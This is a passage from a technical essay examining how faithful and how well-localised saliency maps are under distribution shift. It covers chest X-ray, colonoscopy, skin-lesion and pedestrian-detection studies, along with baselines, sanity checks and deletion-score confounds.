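A finer measure of localisation did not follow accuracy either, and moved in the opposite direction at both new sites. The peak of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell on the annotated finding in 48.7% of cases at NIH, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% in Hanoi. On the findings each new site shared with NIH, AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The annotated findings differed between sites, and Hanoi had cleaner labels, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Limitations of Public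 Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports larger AUROC drops, of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, in some moves between public collections, and the relationship could be different there.

### Training maps to match masks

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained networks to produce Grad-CAM maps that fill the true mask. Their penalty uses the map's average value inside the mask, α, and outside it, β:

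$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,(\beta-\alpha)$$

They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers. They compared this training with ordinary training, and separately with a method that takes its target regions from CLIP, a general model of images and text. Averaged over the 18 combinations of network and dataset, the results were:

| Comparison | Training | IoU at τ = 0.7 | Accuracy |
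|---|---|---|---|
| With ordinary training | CAMAL | 61% | 88.8% |
| | Ordinary | 7% | 85.6% |
| With CLIP regions | CAMAL | 61% | 88.7% |
| | CLIP regions | 5% | 87.5% |

CAMAL increases overlap greatly but accuracy only modestly. It was more accurate than the CLIP method in only nine of the 18 combinations. On the flower photographs, a vision transformer had an IoU of 81% with CAMAL and 10% with CLIP regions, but its accuracy was slightly lower with CAMAL (92.5%) than with CLIP regions (94.2%). Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that the main benefit may be better maps rather than better predictions.

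Networks trained with the CLIP method were about two percentage points more accurate than ordinary networks, although their maps overlapped the true masks no better. The accuracy and overlap figures come from separate runs, but they suggest that a penalty on the map can improve accuracy without directing the network to the right part of the image, perhaps by reducing overfitting.

None of this shows how the networks perform under a distribution shift. Hundal and colleagues use "generalization" to mean accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset, where a shortcut would usually still work. Some of the rise in IoU also comes from the size of the maps, because the penalty is lower when a map fills the whole object, while an ordinary map may have only a small peak above such a high threshold. Better masks may not always be available. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) warns that masks from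 existing segmentation models can be imprecise or irrelevant to the task and can make predictions worse, so its method learns the masks during training.

After such training, a high overlap is mainly evidence that the training worked, as with the fine-tuned networks of Baniecki and colleagues. The overlap could still be informative if it also rose for maps that the training did not target. GradMask acts on input gradients, so its effect on occlusion maps provides a rough check. In the view task, it raised the IoU of the input-gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, but the IoU of the occlusion maps stayed at 0.08. In the site task, the occlusion maps improved about half as much as the input-gradient maps.

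Hundal and colleagues measured overlap only with Grad-CAM, the method they had trained on, but they also removed and restored pixels in order of their map scores. Their network's confidence fell faster than an ordinarily trained network's when they removed the top pixels, and recovered faster when they restored them. The areas under the two curves changed by 13.6% and 6.4%. Maps from their training method therefore seem to describe the network somewhat better, though the two networks may also respond differently to blank pixels.

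### Training maps to match the prediction

Sakib, Roby and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Failures in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Segmentation through Explainability-Driven Analysis*, instead trained the map and the prediction to agree with each other. Their network outlines bulges in the aorta on CT scans and builds on the general-purpose Segment Anything Model (SAM). If p is the predicted probability at a pixel and φ the value of the attention map there, one of the penalties they define is

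$$1-\frac{2\sum p\,\varphi}{\sum p+\sum\varphi}$$

This penalty is 1 minus the Dice score between the map and the prediction, extended to graded values, so training rewards overlap between the two. It does not use the true mask, so if the network labels a neighbouring vessel and the map highlights the same vessel, the penalty is as low as when both are on the aorta. Other parts of the training use the true mask and pull the prediction towards the aorta, but only on the training scans.

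On a set of difficult slices, the finished network raised IoU over a plain SAM network from 78.4% to 95.0% for the outer wall of the aneurysm and from 82.1% to 94.6% for the channel through which the blood flows. Most of that improvement did not depend on the attention map, since removing the map guidance and keeping the other additions still gave IoUs of 93.3% and 90.0%. The researchers selected the difficult slices because the older networks tended to fail on them, which exaggerates the advantage of any new method.

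Sakib and colleagues found that the plain network's segmentation was worse where its attention map and prediction disagreed more. Training the two to agree may remove this possible warning sign, because the network can then make a wrong prediction and produce a map that matches it. The researchers divided the scans from two hospitals by patient, so both hospitals could contribute to training and testing. Testing on scans from a third hospital would show whether disagreement still identifies bad segmentations after this training.

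## Colonoscopy images: confident predictions whose maps miss the lesion

A classifier has no predicted mask, so one can compare its attention map only with the true mask. It also gives a score for the whole image, and medical software often shows that score beside the map as if each confirmed the other. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) checked how often the two disagree in colonoscopy by counting images that got a high polyp score although the map peaked outside the polyp.

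### The networks and the images

The images come from HyperKvasir, a public collection that includes 1,000 polyp images with true masks. These 1,000 also appear among the collection's labelled images, so the researchers set them aside before training. They trained three network designs (EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt-Tiny), three times each, to tell polyps from other views of the lower bowel. The main results are for one EfficientNet-B0, which was 97.3% accurate on 932 test images.

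That accuracy is weak evidence of how well the network detects ordinary polyps. Only 19 of the 721 polyp images used for training showed ordinary polyps, and the other 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed. On the test images, the network detected 98% of the 149 dyed polyps but only two of the six ordinary ones. The 1,000 images with masks all show ordinary polyps, so testing on them already involves a distribution shift from the training images, even though they come from the same collection.

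For each masked image, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco made five maps from the network's final convolutional block. A map failed the pointing game if its highest-valued pixel lay outside the polyp. To compute IoU, they kept the top 20% of each map's pixels. They rescaled the network's scores to better match the results on validation images, then focused on the 172 masked images that scored at least 0.90. Every masked image shows a polyp, so these confident predictions were also correct.

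| Map | Peak misses, score ≥ 0.90 | IoU, score ≥ 0.90 | Peak misses, all 1,000 | IoU, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 0.219 | 76.4% | 0.126 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 0.169 | 79.6% | 0.130 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 0.202 | 72.2% | 0.134 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 0.350 | 40.2% | 0.219 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 0.452 | 45.4% | 0.269 |
| Random map | 82.6% | 0.084 | 83.2% | 0.083 |
| Centred blob | 47.1% | 0.283 | 51.9% | 0.253 |

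Of the 172 high-scoring images, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp on 87 and HiResCAM's on 10. So on at least 77 images, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp and HiResCAM's did not, although both maps were for the same prediction by the same network.

The size of this difference is odd. A standard EfficientNet-B0 averages its feature maps before the final layer, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give identical maps at its last convolutional layer. The maps in this study probably come from a slightly earlier layer, where the proof that HiResCAM is faithful doesn't apply. HiResCAM's low miss rate therefore makes its maps plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

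### What a random map scores

The random maps show how much overlap arises from area alone. If the highlighted region covers a share *a* of the image, the lesion covers a share *g*, and their positions are unrelated, they have about *ag* of the image in common. The expected IoU is then roughly

$$\mathrm{IoU}\approx\frac{ag}{a+g-ag}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.1, this is 0.02 / 0.28, or about 0.07. In the pointing game, a random peak hits the lesion with probability *g*.

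We can check the formula against the study's own figures. The random maps had 15.4% of their total value inside the polyps, so the average polyp covered about 15% of the frame. For a polyp of that size, the formula gives an IoU of 0.095, while the measured mean was 0.083. We would expect a lower mean if the polyps varied in size, because the chance IoU rises more slowly as polyps get larger. For example, if half the polyps covered 5% of the frame and half covered 26%, the expected mean would be 0.085.

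Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also recorded how often the IoU was below 0.10. With the top 20% of pixels kept, the IoU is always below 0.10 for a lesion that covers less than 2% of the frame, even if the map covers the lesion completely. A random map can be expected to exceed 0.10 on any lesion larger than about a sixth of the frame. A fixed threshold therefore partly sorts the images by lesion size. Comparing each map with the chance value for the lesion in that image would be better.

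All five methods had a higher mean IoU than the random maps, but Grad-CAM's advantage in the pointing game came almost entirely from the high-scoring images. On the other 828 images, its peak missed the polyp 82% of the time, compared with 83% for a random map. Many of these images may have contained little that the network treated as evidence of a polyp, but scaling gives even a very weak map a peak of 1.

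### What a blob in the middle scores

Beating a random map is easy when the objects tend to be near the centre. The centred blob is a smooth map that peaks in the middle of the frame and ignores both the image and the network. Its width doesn't matter here, because the top 20% of its pixels always form the same central region.

The blob had a higher IoU and fewer misses than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM. Its lead over Grad-CAM in the pointing game was too small to mean much on the high-scoring images, but was about 25 percentage points on all 1,000 images. Without this baseline, Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.219 might have looked like a success, since it is more than twice the random value.

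HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM clearly beat the blob on the high-scoring images. The blob missed 18.5% of the large polyps and 76.1% of the small ones, while HiResCAM missed 9.3% and 6.5%, so HiResCAM's maps must contain information about where the polyp is in each image. Across all 1,000 images, though, HiResCAM had a lower IoU than the blob, and Eigen-CAM's IoU was only slightly higher than the blob's.

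*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) compares this baseline with class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on three collections of photographs. The blob averaged 52.3 out of 100, and class activation mapping averaged 63.8. A network trained directly to locate objects averaged 75.7, using only the five or ten annotated images per class that the other methods had used for tuning. A few annotations may therefore be more useful for training a locator than for adjusting attention maps.

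A centred blob is a weak baseline when lesions usually appear elsewhere. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) instead averaged the true masks from their training and validation X-rays and used the result as the map for every test X-ray. They scored maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. For collapsed lungs, the average mask scored 0.142, and only one of eight explanation methods, XRAI, did significantly better, at 0.224. For pneumonia, XRAI was again the only method to beat the average mask, with 0.519 against 0.465. Networks trained to locate the findings scored 0.404 for collapsed lungs and 0.596 for pneumonia.

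If a map outscores the average mask, its score can't come only from highlighting the usual place. But a map that scores lower may still be faithful to the model. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube suggests a collapsed lung, and much of the tube may lie outside the true mask. A map that correctly shows a model relying on the tube could therefore score poorly.

### The same network at other hospitals

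Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco then applied the EfficientNet-B0, without retraining, to three other collections. PolypGen comes from six centres, PolypDB comes from three, and ETIS is a smaller set of 193 images.

| Collection | Images | Score ≥ 0.90 | Mean IoU, worst to best method | Centred blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | 1,000 | 17% | 0.126–0.269 | 0.253 |
| PolypGen | 1,410 | 24% | 0.088–0.162 | 0.146 |
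| PolypDB | 3,934 | 19% | 0.101–0.195 | 0.182 |
| ETIS | 193 | 8% | 0.056–0.109 | – |

The maps' overlap was lower in every new collection, but most of the fall could come from the size and position of the polyps rather than the effect of the distribution shift on the network. The best method's overlap fell by 40% on PolypGen and 28% on PolypDB, while the blob's fell by 42% and 28%. Since the blob doesn't depend on the network, its fall must come from the polyps' size and position.

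A larger share of images got a high score on PolypGen than on HyperKvasir, even though the maps overlapped less with the polyps. The external images all contain polyps, so they can't show how often the network would raise false alarms at these hospitals.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

Eigen-CAM had the fewest misses on the high-scoring images, but it would produce the same map for "polyp" and "no polyp". It may have found the polyps only because they stand out, without showing why the network gave its score.

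In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a normally trained one.

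Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Arun and colleagues repeated the first test on chest X-rays. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. A method passed if randomising all the weights changed its maps at least as much as the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays differ from each other. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, but so did Guided Backpropagation. XRAI, which had located the findings best, failed on both. Some of its success may therefore come from the image rather than from what the network had learned.

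The conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation suggest that the verdict depends on the images and on how one measures similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero and they pass easily. The test thus favours noisy methods, even when the noise explains nothing.

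A faithful map may also stay partly the same when the later weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layers can use it, so the lake should stay dark either way. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images instead of randomising weights, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Randomisation can expose a map that doesn't depend on the network, but it can't show that a map is faithful.

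Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco did not randomise the weights. They trained a network on shuffled labels, but only to check their training code. Computing that network's maps would have taken little extra work and shown whether HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM locate polyps even when a network has learned nothing about them.

Another control is to train the network again and see whether the map stays the same. Arun and colleagues compared maps from two separately trained networks with the same design. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad was the least, at 0.176 and 0.270. A repeatable map is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but a blob at the centre of every image would also be perfectly repeatable. A map that mostly reflects the image would change little between runs too, which could explain why XRAI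 did well on this test and badly on the randomisation test.

In the colonoscopy study, miss rates varied widely between training runs and network designs. On the same 172 images, Grad-CAM's miss rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% across the nine networks, and HiResCAM's from 2.3% to 65.7%. Some of this variation may be real, because the networks may rely on different features, and the other eight did not necessarily give these images high scores. Still, a miss rate from one trained network is weak evidence about the explanation method in general.

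### Correct for another reason, or explained wrongly

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, sorted predictions by how the highlighted region overlapped with the true region and by whether the prediction was correct. They used IoU, precision (which they call saliency coverage) and recall (ground truth coverage) to define eight cases:

| Highlighted region | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
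|---|---|---|
| Matches the object | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Covers only part of the object | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Covers the object and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly misses the object | Sufficient context | Distractor |

A polyp image with a high score and a misplaced map belongs under "sufficient context". That name is accurate only if the map is right and the surroundings were enough for the prediction. The network may instead have used the polyp, in which case the map is wrong. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the explanation method carry over into their categories.

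A dermatologist reviewed the results for a network that classifies skin lesions. The "sufficient context" group included harmless lesions whose maps highlighted coloured patches beside the lesion. These patches appeared only in images of harmless lesions. After seeing how many images had maps that missed the lesion, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Highlights on the skin around a lesion were less worrying, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible border.

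The dermatologist's suspicion was reasonable, but the maps alone could not confirm it. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested the same kind of shortcut by editing the images. In their data, 46% of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did. They trained a VGG16 network on these images and then replaced the patches in test images with artificial skin. This changed the prediction from harmless to malignant for 21.1% of the images. When they inserted patches into images of malignant lesions that the network had classified correctly, it reclassified 69.5% of them as harmless.

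They also filled the same areas of the malignant images with artificial skin instead of a patch, and the predictions changed much less, so the effect came from the patch rather than from covering that part of the image. The effect may not have come entirely from a learned shortcut, since inserting patches also changed 33.5% of the correct predictions by a network retrained without patches. A map could also mislead in the other direction. In the removal test, the network still classified most of the harmless lesions as harmless without their patch, so a map that highlighted only the patch would have exaggerated its importance.

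### Erasing the polyp

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco tried one kind of edit, replacing the top 20% of each map's pixels with an average colour and measuring the fall in the polyp score before its conversion to a probability. On the high-scoring images, the average fall was 0.80 for Grad-CAM, 1.66 for HiResCAM and 1.69 for Eigen-CAM. Replacing the same number of random pixels lowered the score by 1.91, so the smaller falls don't show that the polyps mattered. On all 1,000 images, replacing random pixels lowered the score by 0.56 and replacing HiResCAM's pixels lowered it by 0.32, while replacing the pixels chosen by the other four methods raised it on average.

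If the random pixels were scattered over the frame, deleting them would have damaged the texture everywhere, including on the polyp. A better control would delete a region of the same shape elsewhere in the frame. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used such a control to test models that answer questions about medical images, including colonoscopy frames. They erased each lesion by filling it with artificial tissue, and in another copy of the image they filled a region of the same shape elsewhere instead.

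Nine commercial models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions, but still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images after the lesion was erased. None reported it on a blank image, so the question alone did not produce the answer. Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion, but on 20 edited images that specialists accepted, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time. This test, which requires no attention map, gives good evidence that many of the answers did not depend on the visible lesion.

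The same approach could separate the two explanations for a high polyp score with a misplaced map. One would erase the polyp in one copy of the image and the highlighted area outside it in another, and compare each result with a control edit of the same shape:

| Erasing the polyp | Erasing the highlighted area | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score stays | The network used the polyp and the map is wrong |
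| Score stays | Score falls | The network used something else and the map is right |
| Score falls | Score falls | The network used both and the map shows only part of the evidence |
| Score stays | Score stays | Either one is enough, or the evidence is elsewhere |

In the last case, erasing both would show whether either one had been enough.

Results on edited images need to be checked on real ones. After Gurram and colleagues trained a model on edited images, its answers on such images depended much more on whether the lesion was visible. They also tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from one patient's colonoscopy with a polyp in only one frame. On these pairs, it did no better than the model they had started from. It would be useful to test the EfficientNet-B0 on similar pairs.

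That network's errors are the best evidence that it uses a shortcut. All 18 of its false alarms in the test set were on images of dyed tissue where a doctor had removed a polyp, and none were on the 630 other images without polyps. This suggests that the network partly detects the dye or something else about the procedure. Removing the dye's colour from those 18 images and adding it to images of normal bowel would test whether the dye itself is responsible.

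## Pedestrian detection: separating a change of domain from a change in confidence

Attention maps often look better when a network is confident. In the colonoscopy study, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp less often in high-scoring images than in the rest. A network that gives lower scores on data from a new source may therefore produce worse maps on average, even if its maps at each level of confidence are as good as before.

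Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tried to separate the effect of a change of domain from that of a change in confidence for a pedestrian detector. The study scores maps by deletion, blacking out the pixels a map ranks highest and measuring how far the detector's response falls. This score is biased in the opposite direction, making maps for weak detections look better.

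### The detector and the two datasets

The detector, YOLOv8s, draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Florez-Zela ran a version trained on COCO photographs, without further training, on PIE and JAAD, two collections of video filmed from moving cars. Both are new data for the detector, so the study compares two target domains rather than a source and a target.

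Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 annotated pedestrians from each collection. A pedestrian counted as detected if a predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one. The detector found 4,386 of the pedestrians in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. Florez-Zela split the detected pedestrians in each collection into thirds by confidence and drew 100 from each third. The lowest-confidence third ends at 0.284 in PIE but 0.164 in JAAD, so "low confidence" covers a different range in each. The results leave out the pedestrians that the detector missed, who matter most for safety.

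### How D-RISE and Eigen-CAM make their maps

Florez-Zela cropped each image to about three times the height and width of the pedestrian's box, so the box fills roughly a ninth of the crop. The detector's response to a crop x is

$$f(x)=\max_{b}\ \mathrm{IoU}(b,b_0)\,s_b$$

where b<sub>0</sub> is the original box, b runs over the boxes that the detector labels as a person, and s<sub>b</sub> is the confidence of box b. The response falls if the detector loses confidence or if its box moves.

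The first explanation method is D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. It hides random parts of the crop, 2,000 times in this study, and runs the detector on each version. If M<sub>i</sub> is 1 where version i leaves the crop visible and 0 where it hides it, the map is

$$S=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i$$

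with N versions and a probability p, here 0.5, that any given part stays visible. A pixel's value is thus roughly the average response when that pixel is visible. Suppose the response averages 0.6 with the head visible and 0.2 with it hidden. The head gets 0.6, and a patch of pavement that makes no difference gets the overall average of 0.4. If one divided this map by its maximum, the pavement would have a value of 0.67, and τ = 0.3 would highlight the whole crop. An overlap test would have to subtract the background level first, whereas deletion uses only the order of the pixels.

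Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a detector with a planted shortcut. They trained the detector on images with a dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and in their examples the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

The second method, Eigen-CAM, ignores the class score (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, *Eigen-CAM*, 2020). In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) randomized the weights of a tumour classifier's final layer, and the Eigen-CAM maps did not change (correlation 1.000). On a street scene, Eigen-CAM could highlight a parked car as readily as the pedestrian beside it.

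### Deletion step by step

The deletion score comes from *RISE* by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), the classifier method that preceded D-RISE. One ranks the pixels from highest to lowest map value, blacks them out in batches, and records the network's response after each batch. The area under the response curve, divided by the range of the deletion, is the average response over that range. A low value means that the response fell quickly, which counts as a sign of a faithful map.

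Suppose a response starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0 over three equally spaced steps. The area under the curve is 0.33. With a worse ranking, the response might stay at 0.8 after the first step, then fall to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an area of 0.67.

Detectors need a small change to this procedure. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, point out that if two people are in view, blacking out one leaves the "person" score high because the detector still detects the other. They therefore count only boxes that overlap enough with the original one. Florez-Zela multiplies by IoU instead, which has a similar effect.

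The paper's text gives 50% as the maximum share of the crop that the test removes, but its table of settings gives 30%. A shorter range raises the average by leaving out the low end of the curve, so the absolute values are hard to compare with those of other studies.

### Why weak detections seem better explained

A detection whose response starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has an area under the curve of 0.17, half that of the first example. The area is smaller only because the curve starts lower. Each step removes the same proportion of the response as in the first example, so the map is equally good.

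Florez-Zela calls the starting response f<sub>0</sub>. For D-RISE, its Spearman correlation with the area was 0.76 over all 600 detections, and for Eigen-CAM it was 0.74. Dividing the average area by the average f<sub>0</sub> shows how much of the D-RISE trend comes from the starting point:

| Dataset and confidence | Mean f<sub>0</sub> | Mean deletion area | Area / f<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
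| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

Between the low and high thirds, the area more than doubles in PIE and quadruples in JAAD, but the ratio changes much less. The increase in area is mostly an effect of the formula, but someone who compared the raw areas would conclude that the detector's explanations are least faithful when it is most confident.

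Controlling for full-image confidence instead would not have solved this. Within the low-confidence thirds, full-image confidence was almost unrelated to area, while f<sub>0</sub> correlated with area at 0.73 in PIE and 0.80 in JAAD. Cropping evidently changes the response a lot. In PIE's weakest third, no detection had a full-image confidence above 0.284, yet the average f<sub>0</sub> on the crops was 0.338.

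### What remains after matching

Florez-Zela sorted the detections into five bins by f<sub>0</sub> and compared the two datasets within each bin. The gaps below are the PIE area minus the JAAD area, so a positive gap means that the maps look less faithful on PIE:

| f<sub>0</sub> | Detections, PIE / JAAD | D-RISE gap (95% interval) | Eigen-CAM gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 (−0.004 to 0.015) | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.044) |
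| 0.2–0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 (0.013 to 0.055) | −0.003 (−0.047 to 0.040) |
| 0.4–0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 (0.023 to 0.063) | 0.040 (−0.012 to 0.092) |
| 0.6–0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 (0.030 to 0.066) | 0.061 (0.002 to 0.120) |
| 0.8–1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 (−0.013 to 0.034) | −0.008 (−0.119 to 0.104) |

For D-RISE, the gaps in the three middle bins remained significant after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons (p ≤ 0.002). In these bins, a randomly chosen PIE detection had a larger area than a randomly chosen JAAD detection about 70% of the time. No Eigen-CAM gap was significant after the correction (lowest p = 0.115).

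The matching was close enough to trust, because the average f<sub>0</sub> in the three middle bins differed between datasets by at most 0.013, which would change the area by about 0.003. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the tests treat all detections as independent, even though the same pedestrian can appear in several frames.

Without matching on f<sub>0</sub>, the average D-RISE area in the published figures was 0.136 in PIE and 0.088 in JAAD, a gap of 0.048. Averaging the gaps within bins, weighted by the number of detections in each, gives 0.033. About two-thirds of the raw gap therefore remains after matching, and the other third was due to f<sub>0</sub>.

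The same average for Eigen-CAM is 0.032, almost identical to that for D-RISE. Eigen-CAM's gaps are much noisier, so their lack of significance does not show that it has no domain effect. The similarity could mean that much of the D-RISE gap has little to do with D-RISE. A deletion curve depends on the detector as well as the map, and it stays high if the detector can still recognise a pedestrian from the remaining pixels. If pedestrians in PIE are larger or less hidden, the detector may still recognise them with more pixels removed, whatever the map's quality.

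The crops could contribute too. The box around a pedestrian near the edge of the image fills more than a ninth of the crop, so the test must remove a larger share of the crop to cover it. Florez-Zela mentions size, occlusion, lighting and the pedestrian's share of the crop as possible confounds, but had too few detections to control for them. Deleting pixels from the same crops in random order would be a useful baseline. If PIE's curves were higher by the same amount with random deletion, the gap would come from the detector or the images.

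### The same control for overlap scores

Florez-Zela did not measure overlap, but comparing overlap scores seems to require at least as much matching. A fair comparison would match source and target images on confidence, object size and segmentation accuracy.

In the Stanford benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), overlap rose with the first two, which is a reason to match on them. Size can even reverse a ranking of methods. On everyday photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had a mean IoU of 26%, against 43% for Grad-CAM++, but for objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, it had the highest IoU of all the methods, at 33%.

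Matching detections on confidence doesn't control for their size. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) builds on a finding that the chance of a detection being correct depends on the size of its box as well as its confidence. Two detections with a confidence of 0.6 may therefore differ in reliability if one pedestrian is near and the other far away.

Matching on segmentation accuracy gives the source and target images the same limit on the gap between map–truth and map–prediction overlap.

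The slice-by-slice results from the brain-vessel study show how much this could matter. Across all the slices compared, the map's average F1 fell from 0.56 on source data to 0.06 on target data, a drop of 90%. Among the slices that the study counted as well segmented, it fell from 0.64 to 0.40, a drop of 38%. Even these slices are not properly matched, because their average Dice was 0.89 on source data and 0.65 on target data. Matching the slices more closely might shrink the difference further, but only 26 of the 652 target slices were well segmented, which leaves very little data.

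Matching images by accuracy can also hide part of the effect being measured, because a network that relies on the wrong features may segment badly as a result. The matched comparison tests only whether the maps changed more than the loss of accuracy would predict. I would report both the raw and the matched difference, along with the number of unmatched images.

### Deletion or overlap

Deletion has advantages for data from a new source because it needs no true mask or binarisation threshold, and it tests how the network responds rather than where a person would look. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used taps to recognise sinks, although the tap often lay outside the sink's box. A map that highlights the tap scores lower on overlap with the sink, but it can score well on deletion if blacking out the tap lowers the detector's response.

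The weakness of deletion tests is that the network has to process images unlike any in its training data. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested six maps of a breast MRI classifier by painting over patches of the scan. With black patches, the maps' areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, were between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. The researchers then made the network, a transformer, ignore the patches instead. The random order now scored 0.512 and the best maps 0.336. The black patches had apparently disrupted the network so much that their position hardly mattered. YOLOv8s is mainly convolutional, so it has no equally simple way to ignore part of an image.

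The choice of fill can also favour one explanation method over another. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved this for linear models, where setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's value times its weight, while adding noise changes it by the noise times the weight. Methods such as RISE are optimal when pixels are set to zero, and plain gradients are optimal when noise is added.

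D-RISE builds its maps by setting pixels to zero, and Florez-Zela's test does the same. D-RISE's average area was 0.112, compared with 0.350 for Eigen-CAM. The shared procedure probably does not explain the whole difference, and Eigen-CAM should do worse anyway because it ignores the class score, but a test that filled the removed pixels differently would give a fairer estimate. Black pixels also change a dark scene less than a bright one, so a difference in lighting between two datasets could affect the score.

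Some of these problems are milder than they sound. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the deletion score builds up while the images are still fairly normal inputs for the network. The reverse test, which restores pixels to an empty image, gets 80% of its score from very unusual images.

Deletion and location scores can give different impressions of the same maps. In Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, D-RISE barely beat plain gradients on deletion (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better), but the peak of its map fell on the object 85% of the time, compared with 52% for gradients. Florez-Zela had annotated boxes for every pedestrian, so measuring how much the maps overlapped them would have taken little extra work and shown whether the two scores changed together between datasets.

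### Comparing average maps

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a measure of explanation drift that needs neither masks nor altered images. It averages the maps for each dataset and computes

$$\text{ERI-D}=\frac{1}{1+d(\bar E_{\text{source}},\bar E_{\text{target}})}$$

where d is a distance between the two average maps. A score of 1 means that the averages are identical. The main experiments cover other kinds of stability, such as stability under noise and retraining, so they say little about how well this measure works on a real distribution shift.

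A hospital could compute the score on unlabelled scans, but the result would be hard to interpret. The average map changes if lesions appear in different places, and it can stay the same while individual maps get worse. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score even though it is useless.
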